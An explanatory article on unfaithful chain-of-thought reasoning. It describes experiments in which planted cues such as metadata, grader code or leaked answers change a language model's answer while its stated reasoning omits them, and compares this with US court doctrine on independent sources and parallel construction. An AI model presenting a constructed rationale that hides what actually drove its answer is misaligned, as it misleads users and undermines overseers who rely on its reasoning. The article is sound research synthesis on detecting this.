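# When a model's stated reasoning is a constructed route to a conclusion reached otherwise

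## What is a constructed route to a conclusion?

A constructed route is a series of reasons given for a conclusion that something other than those reasons had fixed or steered. People often write them. For example, a manager who has already decided to hire a friend might write selection criteria that the friend meets. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write them too. A constructed route can be a good argument, with true steps and a correct conclusion, and still mislead readers about how the conclusion was reached.

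### How a language model reasons in writing

A language model has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The program reads the whole input, produces a token, adds it to the end of the input and starts over. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as

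S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_0 is the user's input, S_k is the text after k rounds, M is the model, and ⊕ means "attach to the end".

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Users can ask for one ("think step by step"), and developers now train many models to produce one unprompted. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example: finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps helps because the model can do only a limited amount in a single round of computation, and it can use a number written in one round in the next.

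The page need not contain the computation done inside each round. Levy and colleagues ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word. A sensible solver would write down useful intermediate results, but would also do some sums mentally without recording them. Someone who read the board afterwards would find what the solver needed to continue, which may be much less than all the steps the solver took.

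A model's stated reasoning looks like a record of how it reached its answer, because the text is in the first person, runs in order towards the answer, and helps to produce it. Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), an early demonstration of the problem, noted that it is tempting to read these explanations as the model's process for solving a task. Names such as "thinking traces" add to the temptation, and Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to them because they suggest that the text shows something like human thought. Some researchers also treat the text as a record. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that depended on the text being a true account of the computation. The share was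 40% among the 35 medical papers.

Ordinary readers are poor at telling which steps in a model's reasoning mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 graduates chains of thought for school arithmetic problems and asked which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on. The correct choice was the sentence whose removal made the model write something different. Participants chose it 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The wording of a step may not show how much it mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took two steps from one attempt at a geometry problem, both worded along the lines of "maybe I made an error", and reran the model many times from each point. One step did not change the chance of reaching the attempt's final answer, while the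 other raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

People also tend to judge reasoning by whether they agree with the result. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in models' reasoning about moral scenarios. Among 800 participants, trust often followed agreement with the outcome, whether or not the reasoning was flawed. In the user study *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw reasoning traces accepted 64.5% of the answers as correct, and 41.9% of those were wrong. The second figure depends partly on how many wrong answers a test contains, so it doesn't estimate how often readers are misled in everyday use.

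Many users never see a model's original chain of thought. Anthropic, which develops Claude, does not return it to programmers who use its service. They receive at most a summary written by a different model, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation. The summary adds another step between the reader and the computation.

### A tag in the input

A cue is something in the input that points to an answer without being part of the argument for it. Many papers call it a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used six kinds, which cover most of the experiments in the field:

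- a user's or an expert's opinion;
- an earlier answer that appears to be the model's own;
- a visual pattern that marks one option;
- metadata that names the answer;
- grading code that gives the answer away;
- a message that offers the answer as the product of unauthorized access.

Anthropic compares giving a model a cue to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. A student who mentions the note when explaining the choice is being honest. If the student gives a line of reasoning that omits the note, the examiner can't tell from the explanation whether the answer came from the note.

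Suppose a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question many times, with options A to D. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the answer can vary from run to run. Without a cue, the model answers B in 30% of runs. The researcher then adds a tag to the input that looks like file metadata and names B as the correct choice, and changes nothing else. The model now answers B in 80% of runs. In each of those runs, it writes a tidy derivation of B from the facts in the question and doesn't mention the tag.

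These figures are invented for illustration, but the pattern is real. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to a question, then answered C after researchers added metadata pointing to C. Its chain of thought did not mention relying on the metadata.

The stated route is the sequence of reasons the model gives for B. Faithfulness is how accurately that route represents the process that produced the answer. Acknowledgment, which many papers call verbalization, means the model writes that the cue influenced its answer. Merely mentioning the cue doesn't count. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, note that a chain of thought may mention the cue only in a final check, when the cue played no part in the reasoning.

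Once the tag is there, a run can be motivated, aligned or resistant. These categories come from *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026), a study of models' internal activity.

| Outcome | Answer without the tag | Answer with the tag | Share of cued runs in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated: the model switches to the cued answer | A, C or D | B | 50% |
| Aligned: the model would have answered B anyway | B | B | 30% |
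| Resistant: the model keeps its own answer | A, C or D | The same as without the tag | 20% |

The shares assume that the tag never pushes a run away from B, or from one wrong option to another. (Mirtaheri and Belkin did see some switches to an answer that the cue had not named, but few.)

Resistant runs are easy to spot because the tag names B and the model gives a different answer. Motivated and aligned runs both end in B, and the model can write the same derivation, possibly word for word, whether the tag moved it to B or it would have chosen B anyway. The two kinds of run differ in the answer the model would have given without the tag, which the run doesn't contain. A reader with one of the 80 runs therefore cannot tell from the text whether it belongs to the 30 or the 50.

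### What faithfulness asks for

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements. The steps must be causally relevant, so that altering one can alter the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the steps. The account must be complete, meaning that it includes every factor critical to the answer, though it can omit minor details. And the reasoning must be sound by ordinary standards. They are inconsistent about soundness. They say it isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but then count all four requirements as jointly necessary. Treating soundness as optional is more useful here, because a person checking an answer would want a faithful report of the model's reasoning even when that reasoning is bad.

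Judged this way, the motivated runs in the example fail on completeness, because the tag was critical and is missing. It is less clear whether they also fail on dependence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning in terms of a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning, the influence runs P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning, there is also a shortcut P → A, by which the tag affects the answer without passing through the text. But a tag can also work through the text, by making the model more likely to write considerations that favour B, which then lead to B in the normal way. The reader sees the same derivation in either case. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that cues the text never mentions do act partly through the text.

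### Four different complaints about an argument

Stated reasoning can be wrong and still be faithful, meaning that it shows how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model adds a triangle's sides, 5, 12 and 13, mistakenly gets 32, and answers 32 as a result. A reader can see where the answer came from and find the mistake. Reasoning can also be unfaithful when the answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives the triangle's third side as 16, then uses 13 a few lines later without acknowledging the change and gets the right perimeter, so the written mistake did not affect the answer.

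Incompleteness is a matter of degree. A model's computation runs through many parts of the network at once, so a written explanation has to leave most of it out. Zaman and Srivastava therefore argue that an explanation other researchers call unfaithful because it omits a cue may only be incomplete. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Barez and colleagues make completeness a condition of faithfulness. The size of the omission matters more than the label. In the running example, a reader who took the derivation at face value would expect the model to still answer B without the tag, and would be wrong in 70% of runs.

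A model may also write its argument after the answer is fixed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning, and researchers at Anthropic described the same thing when they asked whether Claude is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". It can happen without a cue. A model that can recall the capital of France in one step may still write four sentences leading up to Paris. Cox and colleagues point out that this can be useful when the early answer is right, since the model may do better to keep it than to follow a mistake in its written reasoning. When the early answer is wrong, the model tends either to make up a premise that the conclusion needs (in one of their experiments, that Lionel Messi is a basketball player) or to state true premises and draw a conclusion that does not follow from them.

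Concealing a cue is another separate matter. If the triangle question includes the line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy the total into its last step and answer 32 without indicating that the figure came from the prompt. "Conceal" describes the effect on the reader and doesn't imply intention. A concealed cue can fix the answer in advance or influence the steps as the model writes them. Constructed routes include every case in which a cue steered the answer and the text leaves it out. They also include post-hoc arguments that omit whatever determined the answer, such as the model having remembered it.

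An answer reached this way can still be correct. The tag in the example may well be right, since Anthropic used both correct and incorrect cues in its tests. If B is the correct option, a motivated run can contain a sound derivation of it. Young separates the question of whether an answer is correct from whether the model acknowledged the cue that influenced it, because about 6.7% of the official answers in MMLU, one of the exam collections he used, are wrong. Those errors distort a count of correct answers but don't affect whether a model acknowledged the cue.

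### The comparison with police evidence

Courts meet a similar problem when officers learn a fact unlawfully and then present a lawful route to it. In *Murray v. United States* (US Supreme Court, 1988), officers entered a warehouse without a warrant, saw drugs, left, and came back with a warrant whose application did not mention the first visit. The unlawful entry corresponds to the tag, and the warrant application to the stated route. Every line of such an application may be accurate, and the drugs are real, but the judge still has to decide whether the officers would have applied for the warrant if they had never looked inside. Police sometimes build the second route deliberately to keep the real origin of an investigation out of the record, a practice known as parallel construction.

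## How do courts decide whether evidence had an independent source?

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. United States* (1988), the warehouse case. It is easier to understand if you first know the rule that normally keeps unlawfully obtained evidence out of court, and two earlier decisions that limited that rule.

### The exclusionary rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, so police normally need a warrant to search a home or a warehouse. To get one, they submit a sworn statement, called an affidavit, to a magistrate, a judge who handles such requests. The magistrate may issue the warrant only if there is probable cause, roughly, good reason to think the place contains evidence of a crime.

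The amendment doesn't specify what should happen to evidence when police skip these steps. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court held that federal courts could not keep as evidence letters that a US marshal had taken from a man's house without a warrant. This became known as the exclusionary rule. *Fourth Amendment* (Graveline, 1988) traces how the rule grew. In 1961 the Court extended it to state courts, in *Mapp v. Ohio*, and to testimony about what officers had learned during an unlawful search, in *Silverman v. United States*. The police in *Silverman* had pushed a microphone through a party wall until it touched the heating ducts next door, which carried conversations from all over the house.

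The rule also covers derivative evidence, which police find by using something they learned unlawfully. Suppose officers hear on an illegal wiretap that a suspect keeps his accounts in a garage, and then find them there. Prosecutors can't use the recording, and under *Nardone v. United States* (1939) they generally can't use the accounts either. Lawyers call the accounts "fruit of the poisonous tree" and say that the wiretap taints them. Without this extension, police could easily get around the rule by using an illegal search to learn where to look and then showing the court only what they found afterwards.

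Excluding evidence has a drawback, since the evidence is often reliable and the defendant is often guilty. The Supreme Court has justified the rule mainly as a deterrent, because officers have less reason to search unlawfully if they can't use what they find. It has also limited the rule so that exclusion puts the police in the position they would have been in without the violation, not a worse one. To apply that limit, a judge has to work out what evidence the police would have had if they had obeyed the law.

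### Learning the same fact twice

The limit goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silverthorne Lumber Co., Inc. v. United States* (1920). Federal officers arrested the two Silverthornes, father and son. While the men were in custody, other officials went to the company's office without authority and took all the books and papers they could find. Prosecutors used copies of the important ones to draw up a new indictment. A judge ordered the government to return the originals, but the government then served subpoenas for the same papers. When the company refused to hand them over, the judge fined it $250 for contempt.

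Justice Holmes, writing for the Court, would not let the government do in two steps what it could not do in one, because that would reduce the Fourth Amendment "to a form of words". But he added that facts do not become "sacred and inaccessible" just because the government first learned them unlawfully. If it also learns them from an independent source, it can prove them like any other facts. This exception did not help the prosecutors, who had no other source and were relying on knowledge they had gained from the stolen papers. Holmes also wrote that the company's rights held even if the government could have obtained the papers lawfully.

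In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Segura v. United States* (1984), the government did have another source. Drug agents in New York had been watching Andres Segura and Luz Marina Colon, and on February 12, 1981 they saw Colon deliver a package to a buyer's car. They arrested the buyers and found cocaine. Early that evening a federal prosecutor told the agents they probably couldn't get a search warrant for the couple's apartment until the next day and should secure it in the meantime. At 11:15 p.m. the agents arrested Segura in the lobby, took him upstairs and walked in when Colon opened the door. In a bedroom they saw a scale, jars of lactose and cellophane bags. Two agents stayed in the apartment until the warrant came through, about 19 hours after the entry. The search turned up almost three pounds of cocaine, more than $50,000 in cash and records of drug deals.

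The lower courts had excluded what the agents saw on the first night, and the government did not contest that. The Supreme Court had to decide only about the cocaine, cash and other items that agents first found under the warrant, and it admitted them. Before they entered, the agents already knew every fact that supported the warrant, and Chief Justice Burger reasoned that they would have found the same items if they had watched the building from outside instead. The entry was therefore not even a "but for" cause, meaning one without which the discovery would not have happened. Burger treated but-for causation as necessary for excluding evidence, but not always sufficient.

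Justice Stevens and three other dissenters thought there might well have been a causal link between the agents' entry and the discovery of the drugs. If the agents had stayed outside, Colon or her friends might have moved or destroyed the drugs before the warrant arrived. The majority called this speculation, but its own account of a stakeout was also hypothetical. The two sides disagreed about what else would have changed if the agents had not gone in.

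*Segura* left open what happens when police find the same thing twice. Justice Scalia later illustrated the question with investigators who learn facts x and y through an unlawful entry and fact z some other way. Fact z plainly has an independent source, and the cocaine in *Segura* was like z. Holmes had been writing about facts like x and y, which the government might learn again by lawful means. The bales in the South Boston warehouse were like x and y.

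### The warehouse in South Boston

On April 6, 1983, federal agents acting on tips from informants were following Michael Murray and several associates. At about 1:45 p.m. they saw Murray drive a truck into a warehouse and James Carter drive in a green camper. When the two men drove out about 20 minutes later, the agents saw a tractor-trailer inside, carrying a long, dark container. Murray and Carter handed their vehicles over to other drivers. Agents followed those drivers, arrested them and found marijuana in both vehicles.

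Several agents then went to the warehouse. When nobody answered their demands to open up, a supervisor from the Drug Enforcement Administration forced the door with a tire iron. Nobody was inside, but burlap-wrapped bales were in plain view. The agents left without touching them and kept the warehouse under watch. A magistrate issued a search warrant at 10:40 p.m., about eight hours after the entry. The application did not mention the entry or use anything the agents had seen inside. The agents immediately reentered and seized 270 bales of marijuana, along with notebooks listing the customers who were to receive them.

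Murray and Carter asked the trial court to exclude the evidence, but it refused, and both were convicted. The court of appeals assumed that the forced entry had been illegal but still upheld the convictions.

The Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the independent-source doctrine could cover the bales. The agents had learned about the marijuana once when they broke in and again when they returned with the warrant. If the break-in did not cause the return, excluding the marijuana would leave the government worse off than if the agents had never broken in. The court of appeals had suggested in an earlier case that police can't cleanly seize an object a second time unless they first give it back. Scalia saw no reason to treat objects differently from knowledge, though he accepted that independence may be hard to establish when police have kept the object since first seizing it.

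Everything then depended on whether the search under the warrant was "genuinely independent" of the break-in. *Murray* gives two ways in which it would not be:

- What the agents saw during the entry prompted their decision to seek the warrant.
- Information from the entry reached the magistrate and affected the decision to issue it.

The break-in did not affect the magistrate's decision to issue the warrant. The application contained nothing from it, and the agents had good grounds without it, since they had found marijuana in two vehicles that had just left the building. It was harder to tell whether the break-in had affected the agents' decision to seek the warrant. The trial court had never found that they would have applied for one if they had not gone in. The court of appeals was "absolutely certain" that the entry contributed nothing, but finding facts is the trial court's job. The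 trial court did say that the agents went in partly to stop anyone destroying evidence, which might suggest that they already planned to return with a warrant, but Scalia thought that inference too weak. The Supreme Court set aside the judgment and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the agents would have sought a warrant without the entry.

A warrant application that leaves out a break-in looks the same whether or not the break-in prompted it, like the derivation of B in the earlier example.

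The record in *Murray* was mixed on whether the agents would have sought a warrant if they had not first entered the warehouse. They had strong grounds for one. But Justice Marshall pointed out in dissent that before the entry they had not begun an affidavit and, according to one of the supervisors, had not even discussed getting a warrant. The agent who later wrote the affidavit had been inside the warehouse.

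Marshall's larger worry was that the majority's rule gave officers an incentive to search before getting a warrant. Getting a warrant takes time, and officers with probable cause can still be wrong about what is in a building. If they search first and find nothing, he argued, they have avoided the work of applying for a warrant, and if they find drugs, they can still get one. Scalia replied that an officer who already had probable cause would be foolish to do this, because it would put all the evidence at risk and the prosecution would have to convince a trial judge that the illegal search had made no difference. Marshall thought this risk would not worry officers much, since they write the warrant application and are the main witnesses to their own intentions.

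He was right about the application. The agents lost nothing by leaving the break-in out of it, so a court that checked only the application would deter very little. How well the rule deters unlawful searches depends on how seriously trial judges look into why the officers applied for the warrant. Graveline defended the decision on the condition that courts insist on independence, and thought they should consider the circumstances of the unlawful search and whether the officers acted in good faith.

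### Evidence that police would have found anyway

Prosecutors sometimes make a different claim, that police would have found the evidence lawfully even without the unlawful act. Courts call this inevitable discovery, a doctrine that comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nix v. Williams* (1984). A ten-year-old girl had disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa, and police arrested Robert Williams in another city. They promised his lawyer not to question him on the drive back, but an officer talked to him about the coming snow and said the girl's parents deserved to give her a Christian burial. Williams led them to the body. His statements were inadmissible because the officer had violated his right to counsel.

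About 200 volunteers had been searching the area, and the police called them off when Williams began to cooperate. The Court admitted the evidence of the body because the search would have reached it. Scalia later described the reasoning as an extension of the independent-source doctrine. The body would have been admissible if the volunteers had kept searching and found it, so it would make little sense to exclude it because the police had stopped a search that was going to succeed.

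Independent source and inevitable discovery are still different claims. With an independent source, police did obtain the evidence by a lawful route, and the judge has to decide whether the unlawful act caused them to take that route. The "would have" question in *Murray* helps determine what caused a search that did happen. With inevitable discovery, police never completed the lawful route. *Nix* also requires more than the possibility Holmes dismissed in *Silverthorne*, that the government might have obtained the papers lawfully. In *Nix*, a search was already under way.

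The same distinction applies to a model that answers B when a tag names B. The claim that it would have answered B without the tag is one of inevitable discovery, while the claim that its written derivation led it to B in this run is one of independent source. The first claim can be true when the second is false, because the model might copy an answer it would otherwise have worked out.

### When the connection is real but weak

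Courts sometimes admit evidence that police would never have had without breaking the law. Under the attenuation doctrine, they can do so if the connection between the illegal act and the evidence is remote enough, or if a significant enough event came between them. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), federal agents arrested Wong Sun unlawfully. A court released him, and several days later he returned voluntarily and made a statement. The Supreme Court asked whether the police had obtained the statement by exploiting the illegal arrest or by means sufficiently distinct from it, and it allowed the statement as evidence.

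*Brown v. Illinois* (1975) made that question more specific. Chicago police had arrested Richard Brown in his apartment without a warrant or probable cause. They told him of his right to remain silent, and he made the first of two incriminating statements less than two hours later. The Court held that the warning did not by itself break the connection, and that judges should also consider:

- how much time passed between the violation and the evidence;
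- whether anything significant happened in between;
- how deliberate and flagrant the misconduct was.

The Court applied these factors in *Utah v. Strieff* (2016). An officer stopped a man, without adequate grounds, after he left a house where police suspected drug dealing. A routine check turned up an existing warrant for the man's arrest over a traffic matter, so the officer arrested him, searched him and found methamphetamine. Only minutes separated the stop from the search, which favoured exclusion. But the majority admitted the drugs because the warrant was valid, predated the stop and was unconnected with it, and because the officer had, in its view, been at most negligent.

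The stop in *Strieff* was plainly a but-for cause of the discovery, so the search was not independent of it. Under the attenuation doctrine, courts decide how much influence is too much, partly by considering how badly the police behaved. That factor is meant to deter misconduct and has little to do with how the evidence was found. It would be hard to apply to a language model, whose written reasoning can mislead a reader without anyone intending it.

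### How lower courts apply the tests

Trial judges have sometimes checked only the magistrate's decision. In *United States v. Hill* (2015), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent a case back for that reason. Officers had gone to arrest Eric Barker, who was under supervision after a prison sentence and was suspected of moving house without telling his probation officer. As they secured the apartment, they saw needles, pills, packaging for synthetic marijuana and a homemade tourniquet on Barker's arm. They had acted lawfully up to that point, but they then walked through the rooms looking for more and brought in a drug-detection dog. The dog reacted in many places and led them to a plastic bag tucked into the bathroom ceiling. An agent, Robert Root, applied for a search warrant only after that. Officers then found heroin and other drugs in the search under the warrant.

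The appeals court ruled that the walk-through and the dog sniff were illegal. The trial judge had concluded that the magistrate would still have issued the warrant if Root's affidavit had left them out. That did not settle whether Root would have asked for a warrant without the illegal searches. Root had testified that he had not planned to get one that day. When a lawyer asked when he decided to seek one, he mentioned the paraphernalia, the packaging and the dog's alerts, and said, "At that point we decided to get a search warrant."

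The defendants took this as an admission that the dog had influenced him. The government argued that Root was only giving the order of events. His words fit either reading, since he could have decided after the dog's alert without deciding because of it. The appeals court noted that Root had already lawfully seen a good deal of drug equipment, which supported the government, but it left the question to the trial judge.

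Sometimes the answer is obvious. *Hill* contrasts Root's position with an earlier case from the same court, *United States v. Allen* (2011). Police answering a call about a gunfight found twenty spent shell casings and several trails of blood, one of which led into a store. An officer followed it in and, before the police had a warrant, opened a filing-cabinet drawer and found a revolver. Nobody disputed that the police would have sought a warrant for the store even if the officer had not opened the drawer.

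The same problem arose in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Moore* (2026), which is unpublished and so does not bind later courts. Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, arrested John Henry Moore at his apartment on suspicion of two armed robberies. They could legally check the apartment briefly for anyone who might be dangerous. Moore says they then turned off their body cameras and searched the apartment thoroughly, opening his safe and looking under a mattress. The government denies this. About two hours later, a separate robbery unit obtained a search warrant. The warrant affidavit mentioned the arrest but nothing that officers had seen or taken during it. The unit then searched the apartment and found a black hoodie like the one in videos of both robberies, and a handgun under the mattress that Moore says the first officers had already checked.

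The trial judge assumed that the first search was illegal but still admitted everything, without hearing witnesses, because the magistrate had not relied on anything found in that search. The appeals court agreed about the magistrate. But Moore had also alleged that the robbery unit began seeking a warrant only after the arresting officers told it what they had found. If so, the warrant was tainted, even though its affidavit used nothing from that search and a different unit had applied for it. The judge had made no finding on this, so the appeals court sent the case back for a hearing.

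The government had also argued that the robbery unit's search would inevitably have found all the evidence. Judge Harris replied that this assumed the point in dispute. Inevitable discovery requires a lawful route to the evidence, and the second search would not count as one if the first had prompted it.

### The questions in order

A judge faced with a claim of independent source can work through five questions.

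1. Would the officers have applied for the warrant anyway? If they would not, the evidence fails the test in *Murray* however good the application was, though the justices disagreed about exactly which alternative course of events a judge should imagine. For a model, the matching question is whether it would have given the same answer without the cue.

2. Does the application stand by itself? An application may leave out the unlawful search entirely, as the agents' did in *Murray*. If it does not, the judge can disregard the tainted statements and see whether the rest still amounts to probable cause. A researcher can ask something similar of a model's written reasoning, by checking whether it supports the answer for someone who never saw the cue.

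3. What is there besides the officers' word? The agents in *Segura* had spoken to a prosecutor about a warrant hours before they went in, and the police in *Allen* had a trail of blood. Scalia wrote that judges need not accept officers' assurances when the facts make them implausible.

4. Did anyone disclose the unlawful search? The agents in *Murray* did not tell the magistrate, and the trial court refused to invalidate the warrant for that reason. But Murray and Carter knew about the break-in before their trial and could challenge what came after it. A defendant who never learns of the original source has nothing to challenge, which is why parallel construction can defeat the whole inquiry.

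5. Who has to prove it? In *Moore*, the defendant first had to show that there was a real dispute about why the robbery unit applied. Scalia described the job of convincing the trial court as a burden that officers take on by searching illegally. For inevitable discovery, *Nix v. Williams* requires the prosecution to show that it is more likely than not that the evidence would have come to light.

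## How often do models leave out the cue that changed their answer?

Unlike judges in cases such as *Murray*, who have to work out what influenced the officers, researchers who study language models plant the cue themselves. They know which answer it names, so they can count how often a model's reasoning leaves it out. These counts don't cover most of the influences on a model in ordinary use, which nobody planted. Reported omission rates range from almost zero to almost 100%. They differ between models, but they also depend on how researchers word the cue, who judges the text, and whether the cued answer is right.

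### How the test works

In *Lie to Me*, Young followed the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a cue that names one option.
3. If the answer has changed to the cued option, count it as influenced.
4. Read the reasoning behind each influenced answer and decide whether it acknowledges the cue.

The result is a simple fraction:

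acknowledgment rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the cue ÷ all influenced answers

The third step is meant to remove the aligned runs, in which the model would have given the cued answer anyway, but it misses some because a model can change its answer by chance. In the earlier example, the model answers B in 30% of runs without the tag and 80% with it. Suppose the researcher keeps only questions on which the model's first answer without the tag was not B. With the tag, the model answers B in 80 of every 100 runs, and the researcher would count all 80 as influenced, even though 30 of those answers would have been B on a second try without the tag. Young reduced the problem by setting the models to choose the most likely token every time, which removes most of the randomness.

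Researchers often use only cues that name a wrong answer, because the influence of these cues is easier to establish. *CRoS* (2026), which describes a way of training models to reason more faithfully, explains that if a model gets a question right unaided and then switches to the wrong answer the cue names, the cue is the obvious explanation. If the cue names the correct answer, the model might have found it by itself. But wrong cues are a poor match for *Murray*, because the conclusion in that case was correct and the marijuana was in the warehouse.

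### From 1 in 4 to 3 in 4

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). This pattern influenced the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations rarely mentioned it.

Two 2025 papers tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of cue. When a cue influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models acknowledged cues less often on harder questions. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans tried seven kinds of cue and found that models mentioned a Stanford professor's opinion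 more often than weaker suggestions.

Young tested the six kinds of cue from Chen and colleagues on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from nine developers. The test used 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, all six cues pointed to the same wrong option. There were 41,832 runs in all.

Averaged over the six kinds of cue, the share of answers that the cues changed ranged from 20% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 45% for Qwen3.5-27B. The models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of the changed answers, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young found that a model's size only weakly predicted its acknowledgment rate. Two models with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had rates of 56% and 81%.

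DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for acknowledging the cue, nearly double what Chen and colleagues had found for the same model with the same kinds of cue. Young offers three possible reasons. His cues were more explicit. For example, his grading cue stated the expected answer in plain English, while the original was a few lines of code. The company serving the model may have updated it. His standard for what counted as acknowledgment may also have been more lenient.

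### Who decides what counts as acknowledgment?

Researchers use software to judge chains of thought because there are too many to read by hand. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) tried two methods on the same 10,276 answers influenced by a cue. One method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor suggested", counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The other gave every case to a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, and asked whether the cue served as a reason for the answer or only came up in passing.

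| Kind of cue | Phrase search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata naming the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Answer expected by the grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer from unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

(The table leaves out the visual cue, which changed only 186 answers and adds no text for a phrase search to find.)

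The two methods differ most on the professor cue. In 883 of those 2,034 cases, the first method found an acknowledgment and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened twice. A model can mention that a professor favours B and then argue for B from the facts of the question, without treating the professor's opinion as a reason. If acknowledgment means saying that the cue influenced the answer, Sonnet's figure is more accurate. But Sonnet also inferred influence from the text, and it is in doubt whether the text shows what influenced the answer.

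The models' ranking also depended on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%.

Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate. Zaman and Srivastava checked their AI judge against people, and the two agreed in 80% of cases. But overall agreement can be high even when a judge is bad at spotting acknowledgments of the cue, if most chains of thought plainly don't contain one. People agreed with only 36% of the acknowledgments their judge reported, and the judge found only 31% of the acknowledgments that people found.

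The choice of judge probably also explains part of the puzzle about DeepSeek-R1. Researchers who repeated the Anthropic test in July 2026 had two Claude models judge the same R1 transcripts. Claude 3 Opus, from the period of the original work, gave a rate close to the published one, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 found far more acknowledgment. An acknowledgment rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used, and comparing rates from two papers with different judges is close to meaningless.

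### What reaches the visible answer

Reasoning models first write a chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user, which is usually much shorter. The rates given so far come from the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched each text separately for words connected with the cue, using almost the same cases (10,506 this time, with the visual cue included).

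| Where the cue-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

In about two-thirds of these cases, the answer contained no sign of the cue. In about an eighth, neither the answer nor the chain of thought did. The difference was much larger for some models than for others. None of the 819 influenced answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, contained a cue-related word, although 93% of its chains of thought did. For Qwen3.5-27B, only 19.6% of cases had cue-related words in the chain of thought but not in the answer.

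The models were also more open about some cues than others. When the cue was a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both the chain of thought and the final answer in 58.8% of cases. When the cue was an answer obtained through unauthorized access, they most often mentioned it in the chain of thought but not in the final answer (62.7% of cases).

These figures come from searching for certain words, which is a looser test than checking whether the model acknowledged the cue. Some of the words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", could easily turn up in an ordinary answer to a science question. A chain of thought is also long, so the words have more chances to appear there. A short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it, so a missing cue doesn't show that the model suppressed it, though the effect on the user is the same.

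Commercial chatbots can omit the cue just as often in the text that users see. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and added a line stating which option was correct. When the line was wrong, the models still chose the option it named 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The hint was blunt enough for a model to treat as an instruction, so it isn't very surprising that the models followed it. Leaving it out of the explanation is more worrying, because a patient reading the explanation would think the medical facts had decided the answer.

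### Newer models and hidden reasoning

Anthropic stopped relying on planted-cue tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the grounds that its recent models no longer regularly showed the behaviour the tests depend on. Later work suggests this was premature. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) put a wrong answer in the metadata of GPQA questions and tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model got 60 questions that it could often answer correctly without the planted answer.

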